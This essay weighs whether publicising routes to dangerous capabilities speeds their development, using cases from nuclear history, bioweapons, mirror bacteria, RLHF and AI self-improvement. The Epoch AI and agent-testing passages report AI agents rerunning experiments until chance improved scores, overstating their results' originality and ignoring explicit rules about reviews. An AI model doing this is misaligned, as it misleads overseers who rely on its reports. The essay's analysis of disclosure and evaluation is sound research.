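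The dispute since then has been about whether to slow the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care over what researchers disclose but opposes slowing discovery. Goldwasser argues that people trust a cryptographic system because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

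The NSA is reportedly considering stricter rules, including requiring security clearances for sensitive work and letting the agency see significant findings first. Because it breaks codes, the agency also has its own reasons to want that early access. The case for a pause is strongest if China's laboratories are well behind and would gain most by stealing American results. If they are close to finding the weaknesses themselves, a pause mostly delays the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders need to know about. The two separate discoveries support Goldwasser's side, though both companies are American and had some of the world's strongest models.

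### Missing papers in 1942

Stopping publication can also reveal information. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. In early 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found nothing about his discovery and no new papers on nuclear fission. The leading American physicists in the field seemed to have stopped publishing.

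Flerov concluded that the research had become secret and that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme, and the government ordered work on uranium to resume that September.

Flerov's letter may have made little difference, because Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in the autumn of 1941. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* describes both the letter and the intelligence, and it is hard to say how much the letter added. Physicists had also published openly about fission until 1940, and Flerov took the silence that followed as a sign that other governments were taking the bomb seriously.

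The secrecy he noticed had begun with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who asked colleagues in early 1939 to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb. A French team published anyway, reporting in April that each splitting uranium atom releases several neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction plausible. Within days, German physicists had written to two ministries about possible uses. This is one of the clearest cases of capable people acting on a publication, although the French paper was a research result, not a warning.

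Szilard had more success the next year, when he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. In Germany, the physicist Walther Bothe got a discouraging result from graphite that was not pure enough, and the programme there relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, because cost also influenced the choice and some German scientists suspected impurities. But withholding a specific measurement seems to have been more useful than hiding that anyone was interested.

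American physicists stopped publishing on a subject that had recently filled the journals, and anyone who looked for the papers could see they were missing. Stopping gradually might have been less revealing. AI companies that have been publishing hundreds of mathematics papers face the same problem if they suddenly publish nothing about codes.

### The cobalt bomb

Szilard later tried the opposite approach. On 26 February 1950, a few weeks after President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, he joined three other scientists in a University of Chicago radio discussion. He said it would be easy to design a hydrogen bomb that spread enough long-lived radioactivity to kill everyone on Earth. The version that became famous surrounds the bomb with cobalt, which the explosion makes radioactive. Szilard wanted to show where the arms race was heading, and did not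 want anyone to build such a bomb.

The chemist James Arnold checked the idea later that year. He thought it was physically possible but doubted that the fallout would spread evenly enough to kill everyone.

Szilard's idea was new to the public but less so to governments. The American military had studied radioactive materials as weapons since the Second World War and was already testing some of them. No country is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb. In 1957 Britain put a little cobalt in a test device in Australia, but only to help measure the explosion.

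General Douglas MacArthur came closest to taking up the idea. In interviews published after his death in 1964, he said he had wanted to lay a belt of radioactive cobalt across the north of Korea to keep Chinese troops out. Trucks and aircraft would have spread the cobalt without a bomb. He could have got the idea from Szilard's publicity, from the military's own research or from hospitals, which were beginning to treat cancer with radioactive cobalt. The government never carried out his plan.

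Governments that could have built the weapon knew about it for decades and apparently did not build it. The most likely reason is that it has little military use, because an attacker cannot keep the fallout away from its own people. Szilard's warning would have been more dangerous if he had described something a government badly wanted.

The warning also had few clear benefits. There was no defence to build, and the warning did not stop the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952. It did help make the public think about fallout. A cobalt doomsday device was central to the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, which may have done more than the original broadcast to make people fear accidental nuclear war.

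### Al-Qaeda's memo

The best-known evidence of attention hazard comes from a computer used by al-Qaeda's leaders. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought it in Kabul in late 2001, after the Taliban had fled, and published some of its contents in *The Atlantic* in 2004. They included an April 1999 memo from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, to its military chief, Mohammed Atef. Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how simple they were to make.

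American officials had been worrying in public. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to threaten a city.

The memo is unusually good evidence because Zawahiri was writing to a colleague and had no apparent reason to flatter or frighten Western readers. Al-Qaeda then initially set aside a few thousand dollars, recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and later a Malaysian with a biology degree, and set up a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion ended the project in 2001. Investigators found no sign that the group had produced a usable weapon.

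But Zawahiri's explanation cannot be complete. A former member testified that al-Qaeda had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, so its interest in weapons of mass destruction began before Cohen held up his bag of sugar. In Japan, the cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and had tried anthrax before that. These were among the most heavily reported events of the decade. Zawahiri was also trying to persuade Atef to support a project, and saying that the enemy feared these weapons would have helped his case.

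Biological weapons were already fairly well known, but the warnings seem to have led al-Qaeda to believe that they were easy to make. That was largely wrong for a group with so little expertise, and al-Qaeda spent money on a programme that failed. The result might have been much worse if the officials had said which steps were difficult and how to get around them.

The same publicity also helped defenders. In 1999 the US government set up a national stockpile of medicines, partly out of fear of biological attacks. The stockpile supplied antibiotics in 2001, when someone posted anthrax to politicians and news organisations. Officials could probably have made the case for a stockpile with fewer public remarks about how easily an amateur could make a weapon.

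### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about *mirror bacteria*, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life uses left-handed building blocks for its proteins and right-handed ones for its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. The scientists feared that human, animal and plant immune systems would largely fail to recognise it, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria could not attack it. It might then spread through much of the living world.

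The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published their article with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless strong evidence showed them to be safe. They thought that building one would take at least ten years and a great deal of money. This was a large part of the case for speaking publicly, because nobody could quickly use the warning to build one, and scientists and governments had time to agree on limits before careers and companies depended on the work. They also wanted specialists in other fields to look for mistakes in their reasoning, which would have been harder to arrange in private.

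*Wired* had already suggested in a 2010 headline that mirror cells might kill us all. Laboratories had been making mirror-image proteins since the early 1990s, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which is useful in a drug. But few people had examined the danger carefully.

In the first visible response to the warning, Kate Adamala, one of its co-authors, stopped working towards a mirror cell. Scientists held meetings on the risks in Paris, Manchester and Singapore during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Some would allow work on a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it could make drugs cheaply. Others fear that it would remove one of the main obstacles to making a whole mirror cell.

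The warning about mirror bacteria seems to have moved capable people away from trying to build one, but it had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could make progress towards a mirror cell, many of the people who ran them could be reached through one journal, and some of them had signed the warning. Nobody was likely to make much money from the bacterium, since mirror molecules offer most of the medical benefits without it. By contrast, a warning about a flaw in popular software reaches thousands of strangers, some of whom make a living from such flaws.

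It is harder to tell whether interest in building mirror bacteria has also risen. Far more people have heard of them than in 2024, and a government or group that wanted to use them as a weapon would not announce it. No laboratory appears to have publicly started trying to build them since the warning, but only two years have passed, and the work would take at least ten.

A partial test would compare papers, grants and new researchers in two areas before and after December 2024: the steps needed specifically for a self-reproducing mirror cell, and mirror molecules for medicine. If the mirror-cell work grew more slowly, that would suggest the restraint is working among scientists who publish. Suppliers of mirror-image building blocks could provide some evidence about those who don't, because a serious attempt to make a mirror cell would need far larger quantities than most drug research does.

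## AI safety researchers who name routes to dangerous capabilities

Unlike mirror biology, AI has thousands of capable developers who could make enormous sums from it, and many of them read safety research. A paper explaining how an AI system could become dangerous may therefore reach the people best able to build such a system.

People who argue about whether naming a route to a dangerous capability speeds up its development often cite two episodes. Early writing about the dangers of superintelligence may have inspired the companies that now want to build it, and ChatGPT used a technique that safety researchers developed. In both episodes, the people involved did more than name a danger, so neither is a pure case of attention hazard.

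### Superintelligence and the founding of AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, has written since the 1990s about *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to bring about superintelligence quickly, but within a few years he came to see it as a threat to human survival.

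On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when few people took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) presented the remark as Altman's retort to a man who had more or less blamed him for humanity's coming destruction.

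Altman knows why he helped found OpenAI, so his account deserves some weight. But he was needling a critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to take literally. The dates fit his narrower claims better. DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Thiel became one of their first backers. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which drew on Yudkowsky's work, and Altman recommended it in early 2015. OpenAI launched in December 2015, partly because its founders did not want Google to develop powerful AI alone.

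The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence by 2008, so he did not need Yudkowsky or Thiel to suggest the idea. Yudkowsky's circle gave DeepMind access to a rich investor, which probably mattered more to the company than Yudkowsky's writing about the danger.

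Other developments help explain why the companies grew when they did. Neural networks began winning contests in 2011 and 2012, and computing was getting cheaper. In 2017, Google researchers working mainly on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The early warnings plausibly brought serious investment in AGI forward by a year or more, but someone would probably have tried to build it without them.

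Some people in AI safety think the influence was good on balance, because the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI at least took the danger seriously. If they had not led the field, a financial firm or a less cautious technology company might have. Altman suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for his influence. However, these companies now compete so hard that each finds it difficult to slow down alone. Some of that competition exists because people who were worried about AI founded several companies instead of one.

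Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that AGI was possible and could decide humanity's future, but they did not publish instructions for building it. Their argument also gives an ambitious reader a reason to want to build it first. Al-Qaeda's leaders similarly took American officials' fear of biological weapons as a reason to want them.

### Learning from human feedback

The dispute about ChatGPT concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In its usual form, people compare pairs of answers from an AI model, and a second model learns to score answers so that it can predict which one people will prefer. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

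1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

This is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 88 per cent when A is two points ahead. Developers then train the first model to produce answers with high scores.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI behave well was to have people judge what it did. He expected serious problems once AI became hard to judge, but believed nobody could study them properly without a working basic version. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

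The method was not entirely new, since researchers had been training simple programs with human feedback since at least 2008. Developers could also use supervised learning, which trains a language model to imitate good answers and does not need the scoring model.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that supervised learning did nearly as well for commercial purposes, and that companies would have adopted RLHF as soon as it mattered to them. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also thought delay had a downside, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change.

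His main critic in the discussion beneath *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. Habryka argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He said that no other company focused on building more capable AI had set up its own RLHF system in roughly the year and a half before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. He found this a little surprising if RLHF was bound to happen.

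The commenters looked for comparisons that would settle the matter. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 by supervised learning and the next with RLHF, and Christiano thought the second was only modestly better, though their training data may also have differed. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in February 2023. An outsider had guessed that it was trained without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as Bing did.

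OpenAI's research in early 2022 offers some support for Habryka. People preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But the original GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison does not show how much RLHF added beyond supervised learning.

Christiano and Habryka eventually put numbers on their disagreement. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF. He estimated that all his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI forward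 by perhaps a few days.

These are guesses by two well-informed people, neither of whom was neutral about the outcome. Christiano pointed out that if someone credits ChatGPT with a big share of all AI investment, and does the same for GPT-3, Google's decisions and better chips, the shares soon add up to far more than the total. Habryka's estimate of $10 billion avoids this problem because it is a small share of the $200 billion to $500 billion in total investment he was comparing it with.

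Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that most research has its effect by bringing something forward. That is right, but it means that researchers who discount the harm of publishing because others would soon have found the method must discount the benefit for the same reason.

Christiano conceded that some safety researchers' help in training large language models was a stronger argument against them than their work on RLHF. In both cases they contributed working systems and years of engineering, which is much more than naming a route. If several years of that work brought powerful AI forward by days or weeks, a few paragraphs about a possible capability would normally have a smaller effect. The exception would be an easily implemented idea that hardly anyone had considered.

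### Withhold, publish or share selectively

MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that the institute would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means for a machine to pursue a goal, and could not predict where its ideas would lead.

MIRI used two pieces of mathematics to illustrate how hard it is to tell which ideas are safe to publish. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each answer, so that a programmer knows how large the error could be. It does not make computers faster, so an idea like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI thought a good theory of safe AI might resemble either one, and that it might take five or ten years to tell which.

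MIRI's researchers also said that the prospect of publication made them think less freely. They held back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and reported that their thinking went further at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussions private. This is only their own impression, but it is a reason for secrecy even if most of the ideas are harmless, because researchers could develop an idea first and decide later whether to release it.

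The institute expected substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders, and other researchers might waste time rediscovering its results. It also accepted that its worry mattered less if AGI was near, because companies would build it with existing methods before abstract theory could help them.

In 2020 MIRI said that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed. Outsiders cannot tell whether open criticism would have saved the research or exposed its weaknesses sooner, nor whether secrecy prevented any harm. The institute has since turned to public warnings. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence. This is compatible with the 2018 policy, which withheld technical ideas but not the opinion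 that AI is dangerous.

The case for publishing is that, for most safety research, the people who could misuse it already know what is in it. AI companies have large research staffs and strong reasons to look for new capabilities, while safety researchers are a small part of the field. A safety researcher who thinks of a promising route should usually expect that somebody at a leading company has thought of it too. Regulators, academics and the public are less likely to have thought of it, and they cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard of. Christiano similarly argued that if RLHF carried special risks, people were much more likely to avoid them by understanding them than by hoping nobody would think of using it.

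But a company that has heard of an idea may still not be working on it. It might have 200 possible projects and the staff for ten, and a respected researcher's warning that one of them would work could move that project up the list. Smaller companies and governments may also know less than the leading laboratories. The argument is much stronger when developers are already putting serious effort into the route than when they have only heard of it.

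Selective sharing is meant to inform defenders without informing everyone. MIRI said its policy would still let it share a finding later with other closed research groups or with organisations that take security seriously. But whoever holds the information can often set conditions on what recipients may say.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to a version of the model without some of its usual safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its report, but readers cannot know whether OpenAI asked for any changes. An evaluator without such an agreement could write more freely but would have less access to the model.

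### When companies announce the route themselves

Safety researchers have warned for decades that AI might improve itself, with each version helping to design a better one. AI companies now describe this as a plan. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training from fairly vague instructions. It also reports that Anthropic said in June that no AI system had yet designed its successor without human help, but that such full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to Anthropic, Claude could already do the incremental work between major advances, and people made only a single-digit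 percentage of the decisions about direction.

After announcements like these, a safety researcher who writes that automated AI research could be dangerous is not alerting anyone to the idea. Far more people hear about OpenAI's target date than read a typical safety paper, and the company is spending heavily to meet it. A rival deciding whether to invest in automated research would learn more from the date and the spending than from any warning.

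A company can announce a goal without revealing how it plans to reach it, and when the goal is well known, the method is usually the sensitive part. If a safety researcher worked out which obstacle was holding up automated research and how to remove it, publishing the answer could still help a competitor.

Lawmakers have begun to name dangerous capabilities too. In September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A second definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment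 of humanity. The regulator would look for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise their removal.

*Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with listed "precursor" traits. These capabilities have been part of the public debate for years, and the summary does not explain how to produce them, though a foreign government could in principle read the list as a guide to what US lawmakers fear most. Congress cannot ban a capability without describing it. The bill, which has not become law, would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, so unlike a prize, it would make the named goal less attractive to pursue.

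### What AI models did with a published method

If AI agents do much of the research, how much a warning helps a developer will depend partly on what the agents can do with a hint. A test by the research group Epoch AI gives some early evidence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked AI models to invent a training method as good as SDPO, which human researchers had recently published. SDPO lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

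GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

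Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their reports overstated how original the results were. A company that set agents to work on a named route could therefore wrongly believe it had succeeded, unless people checked the results carefully.

Epoch AI then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method it derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither model matched the original result.

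The newer models were also more capable than the older ones, so the difference in their scores doesn't isolate the value of knowing about the paper. Astra might have beaten Sol even if neither had seen the paper, by writing better code or planning its experiments more sensibly. Epoch AI had good evidence that Astra used what it remembered, since Astra searched the starting code for the name "SDPO". This shows that the knowledge contributed to Astra's score, but not how much.

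Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, and the model still did not match the original result. Comparing Fable 5's scores with and without the paper is a better way to judge the value of the information than comparing Sol with Astra, because the model stays the same. However, a single run of each kind could easily differ by luck. To estimate how much of Astra's advantage came from ability, Epoch AI could run Sol and Astra on a different method that was published after both had finished training.

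A complete paper also contains far more than a warning usually would. A closer test of attention hazard would run the same model with no hint, with one sentence naming the general direction, and with the full paper. Suppose scores typically vary between runs by 20 per cent of SDPO's gain. About 16 runs in each condition would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large between any two conditions. At $2 an hour for each processor, the 48 runs would cost a little under $300,000. Epoch AI could do this safely with a harmless training method, and the result would help to show how much a hint helps without the details.

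### Do AI agents make it cheaper to follow a warning?

Changing topics can hurt a scientist's career, which isn't a concern for AI agents. In a study of how weak models could supervise stronger ones, Anthropic ran nine AI research agents in parallel and gave each a different direction to explore. A human research group would have needed nine people willing and able to pursue those directions. A company with enough computing power can now give agents a published list of ideas as instructions and start on all of them the same day.

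Agents are most useful when a computer can check the result. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI was good at "systematically exploring this long tail and knocking off the easiest of the problems". Many capabilities are harder to measure than the correctness of a proof or the speed of a program. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes tests in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering but ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek reviews. The researchers who had done the original studies rejected the results.

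When Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models try to improve a training method without internet access, the models differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ingredients similar to ones in the existing literature. These agents were better at recombining known techniques than at inventing new ones, which is a reason to worry more about publishing a method than about naming a goal.

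Evidence also suggests that AI speeds up people who already know what they are doing. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

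A general speed-up does not necessarily shrink a newcomer's disadvantage relative to a specialist, though. Suppose a newcomer needs a year to learn a subject and another year to do the work, while a specialist needs only the second year. If AI makes the work 1.8 times as fast but does not speed up the learning, the newcomer takes about 19 months and the specialist about seven, so the newcomer takes nearly three times as long instead of twice as long. The disadvantage shrinks only if AI speeds up learning more than it speeds up the work. METR's experiment did not test this, because it gave everyone the same fixed task.

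Cheap agents also make a warning less useful to an adversary in one respect. If agents let the adversary in the earlier example try 50 of the 100 possible avenues instead of five, the chance of success without a warning rises from 5 to 50 per cent, and with all 100 it is close to certain. AI therefore makes a warning easier to act on, but also makes it more likely that somebody would have found the route without one. The danger is probably greatest when agents can follow a clear suggestion but cannot yet search well enough to come up with it.

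### Estimating one warning's effect

A researcher deciding whether to publish can at least write down what the answer depends on. One way is to compare the time that a warning gives to people who would build the dangerous capability with the time it gives to defenders:

change in harm = *h* × (*p* × *q* × *m* − *s* × *d*)

- *p* is the chance that capable developers had overlooked the route.
- *q* is the chance that, having overlooked it, one of them pursues it after the warning.
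- *m* is how many months sooner the capability then arrives.
- *h* is the harm in each month that the capability exists without a defence.
- *d* is how many months sooner a defence arrives because of the warning.
- *s* is the share of the harm that the defence prevents.

The formula assumes that the capability would arrive before the defence with or without a warning. If the defence is certain to come first, neither side's head start matters much.

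The table applies it to three invented cases. In the first, a safety researcher warns about automated AI research after several companies have announced they are pursuing it. The second concerns a small training change that would make a freely downloadable model much better at cyberattacks. Almost nobody has thought of this change, and anyone with a few thousand dollars could make it. The third concerns an equally obscure route that would need a new kind of computer chip, several billion dollars and many years of work.

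| | Already announced | Obscure and cheap | Obscure and costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance developers had overlooked it (*p*) | 2% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that one then pursues it (*q*) | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| Months sooner if they do (*m*) | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| **Expected months sooner for the capability** | **0.02** | **5.8** | **0.3** |
| Months sooner for the defence (*d*) | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Share of harm prevented (*s*) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
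| **Months' worth of harm averted** | **0.25** | **2** | **1** |
| Effect of publishing | less harm | more harm | less harm |

Whether announcing the route does more good than harm depends on *p*, the chance that developers had overlooked it. If *p* were only 2 per cent, the warning would do more good than harm even if it gave developers ten months instead of one. If it gave them one month, staying silent would make sense only if the researcher believed *p* was at least 28 per cent.

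For the cheap route, whether publishing is better than silence depends mainly on how much sooner the warning brings a defence. Publishing would still be harmful if *p* were 40 per cent instead of 60. But it would be very slightly better than silence if the warning brought the defence forward by a year instead of four months. If the defence worked completely, it would need to arrive only about six months sooner for publishing to be the better choice.

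Whether to publish the costly route depends almost entirely on whether somebody would pay for it. If *q* is 2 per cent, publishing looks sensible, because defenders gain more than the few people who might act on it. If *q* is above about 7 per cent, publishing would do more harm than good. A researcher who thinks a government badly wants the capability should therefore be more careful than the cost alone would suggest.

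In this model, the harm per month, *h*, affects how much effort the decision deserves but not which option is better, because it multiplies both sides. If each undefended month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a global catastrophe, publishing the cheap route would add nearly 0.4 points, an extraordinary amount of harm from one paper. If the route led only to more spam, a long debate about publishing it would hardly be worthwhile.

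Nobody can measure most of these inputs, but some evidence can narrow their range. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best freely downloadable model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best private models did six or seven months earlier. If the leading companies already have a capability, others may get it within about half a year even if nobody publishes a warning, so *m* for those followers is unlikely to be much more than that. We can't use this lag to estimate *m* for routes that the leading companies have missed, where *m* also depends on how much newcomers would duplicate one another's work.

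A researcher could estimate *p* by asking several AI models to suggest routes to the capability, without hinting at the answer. If the researcher's route appears in most of their lists, developers have probably seen it too. If it never appears, it may be obscure or just a bad idea. A researcher's own sense that an idea is original may be unreliable, because other people may have had the same idea and kept quiet for the same reason.

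When several researchers could each publish a dangerous idea, none of them can judge the overall risk from their own chance of error alone. Suppose ten researchers have independently found the same easy route to a dangerous capability, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It is a good reason to consult others before publishing, and to take it seriously when others who could have published an idea have not.

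### Telling fewer people, or telling them less

A researcher with an obscure and dangerous idea has options between silence and full publication. For the cheap route, suppose that a private disclosure reaches enough defenders to achieve three-quarters of the benefit of full publication, with a 10 per cent chance of leaking in full. Suppose also that a public description of the risk without the method achieves the same three-quarters, but saves developers four months instead of twelve because they still have to work out the details.

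| Option for the cheap route | Expected months sooner for the capability | Months' worth of harm averted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | none |
| Publish everything | 5.8 | 2 | 3.8 months more harm |
| Describe the risk without the method | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 months more harm |
| Tell defenders privately | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 months less harm |

Private disclosure is the best of these options as long as the chance of a leak stays below about 26 per cent. But the right recipient is harder to choose in AI than in ordinary software security. Software companies usually want to fix flaws in their products, whereas an AI company that learns of a route to a powerful new capability may want to build it, and its safety staff may be unable to prevent that. A researcher who tells only the leading companies could thus inform the people most likely to pursue the idea.

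It may be safer to tell a government body or an independent evaluator, although a government might want the capability for itself. The researcher can also divide the information, for instance by giving AI companies a test that detects the capability and sharing the method for producing it only with a small group that checks whether the test works. This would be slower than telling everyone, and the small group might make mistakes that a larger one would catch.

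Describing the risk without the method is better when defenders mainly need to know what to look for. A company can test whether its model is unusually good at cyberattacks without knowing every way someone might have made it so, and a regulator can require that test. But defenders sometimes can't build a defence without the details, and a vague warning is harder for other experts to check. If a researcher says a danger exists but refuses to explain why, readers have to decide whether to trust the researcher, and false alarms will make them take later warnings less seriously.

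Even a vague description can reveal a lot: readers of a cryptographer's coded message recovered the title of an unpublished paper. It is therefore worth asking capable AI models and a couple of specialists who don't know the method to try to reconstruct it from the draft. If they can do so in an afternoon, publishing the draft would in effect publish the method.

As with software flaws, delay helps mainly if defenders use the time. If a small group spends six months building a defence against the route, the researcher can then publish with much less risk, and outsiders can check both the idea and the defence. MIRI noted that waiting also leaves other researchers less time to build on a finding and makes independent discovery more likely.

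How long a researcher should delay publishing an idea depends on how soon others would find it. If the chance of rediscovery is 15 per cent a year, the chance that someone else finds the idea within six months is about 8 per cent. It rises to 29 per cent if the yearly chance is 50 per cent, and to 68 per cent if the yearly chance is 90 per cent. As AI agents get better at searching, a delay that was reasonable a few years ago may protect very little. A researcher who chooses to wait should set a date to reconsider and check regularly whether new models have begun to generate the same idea.
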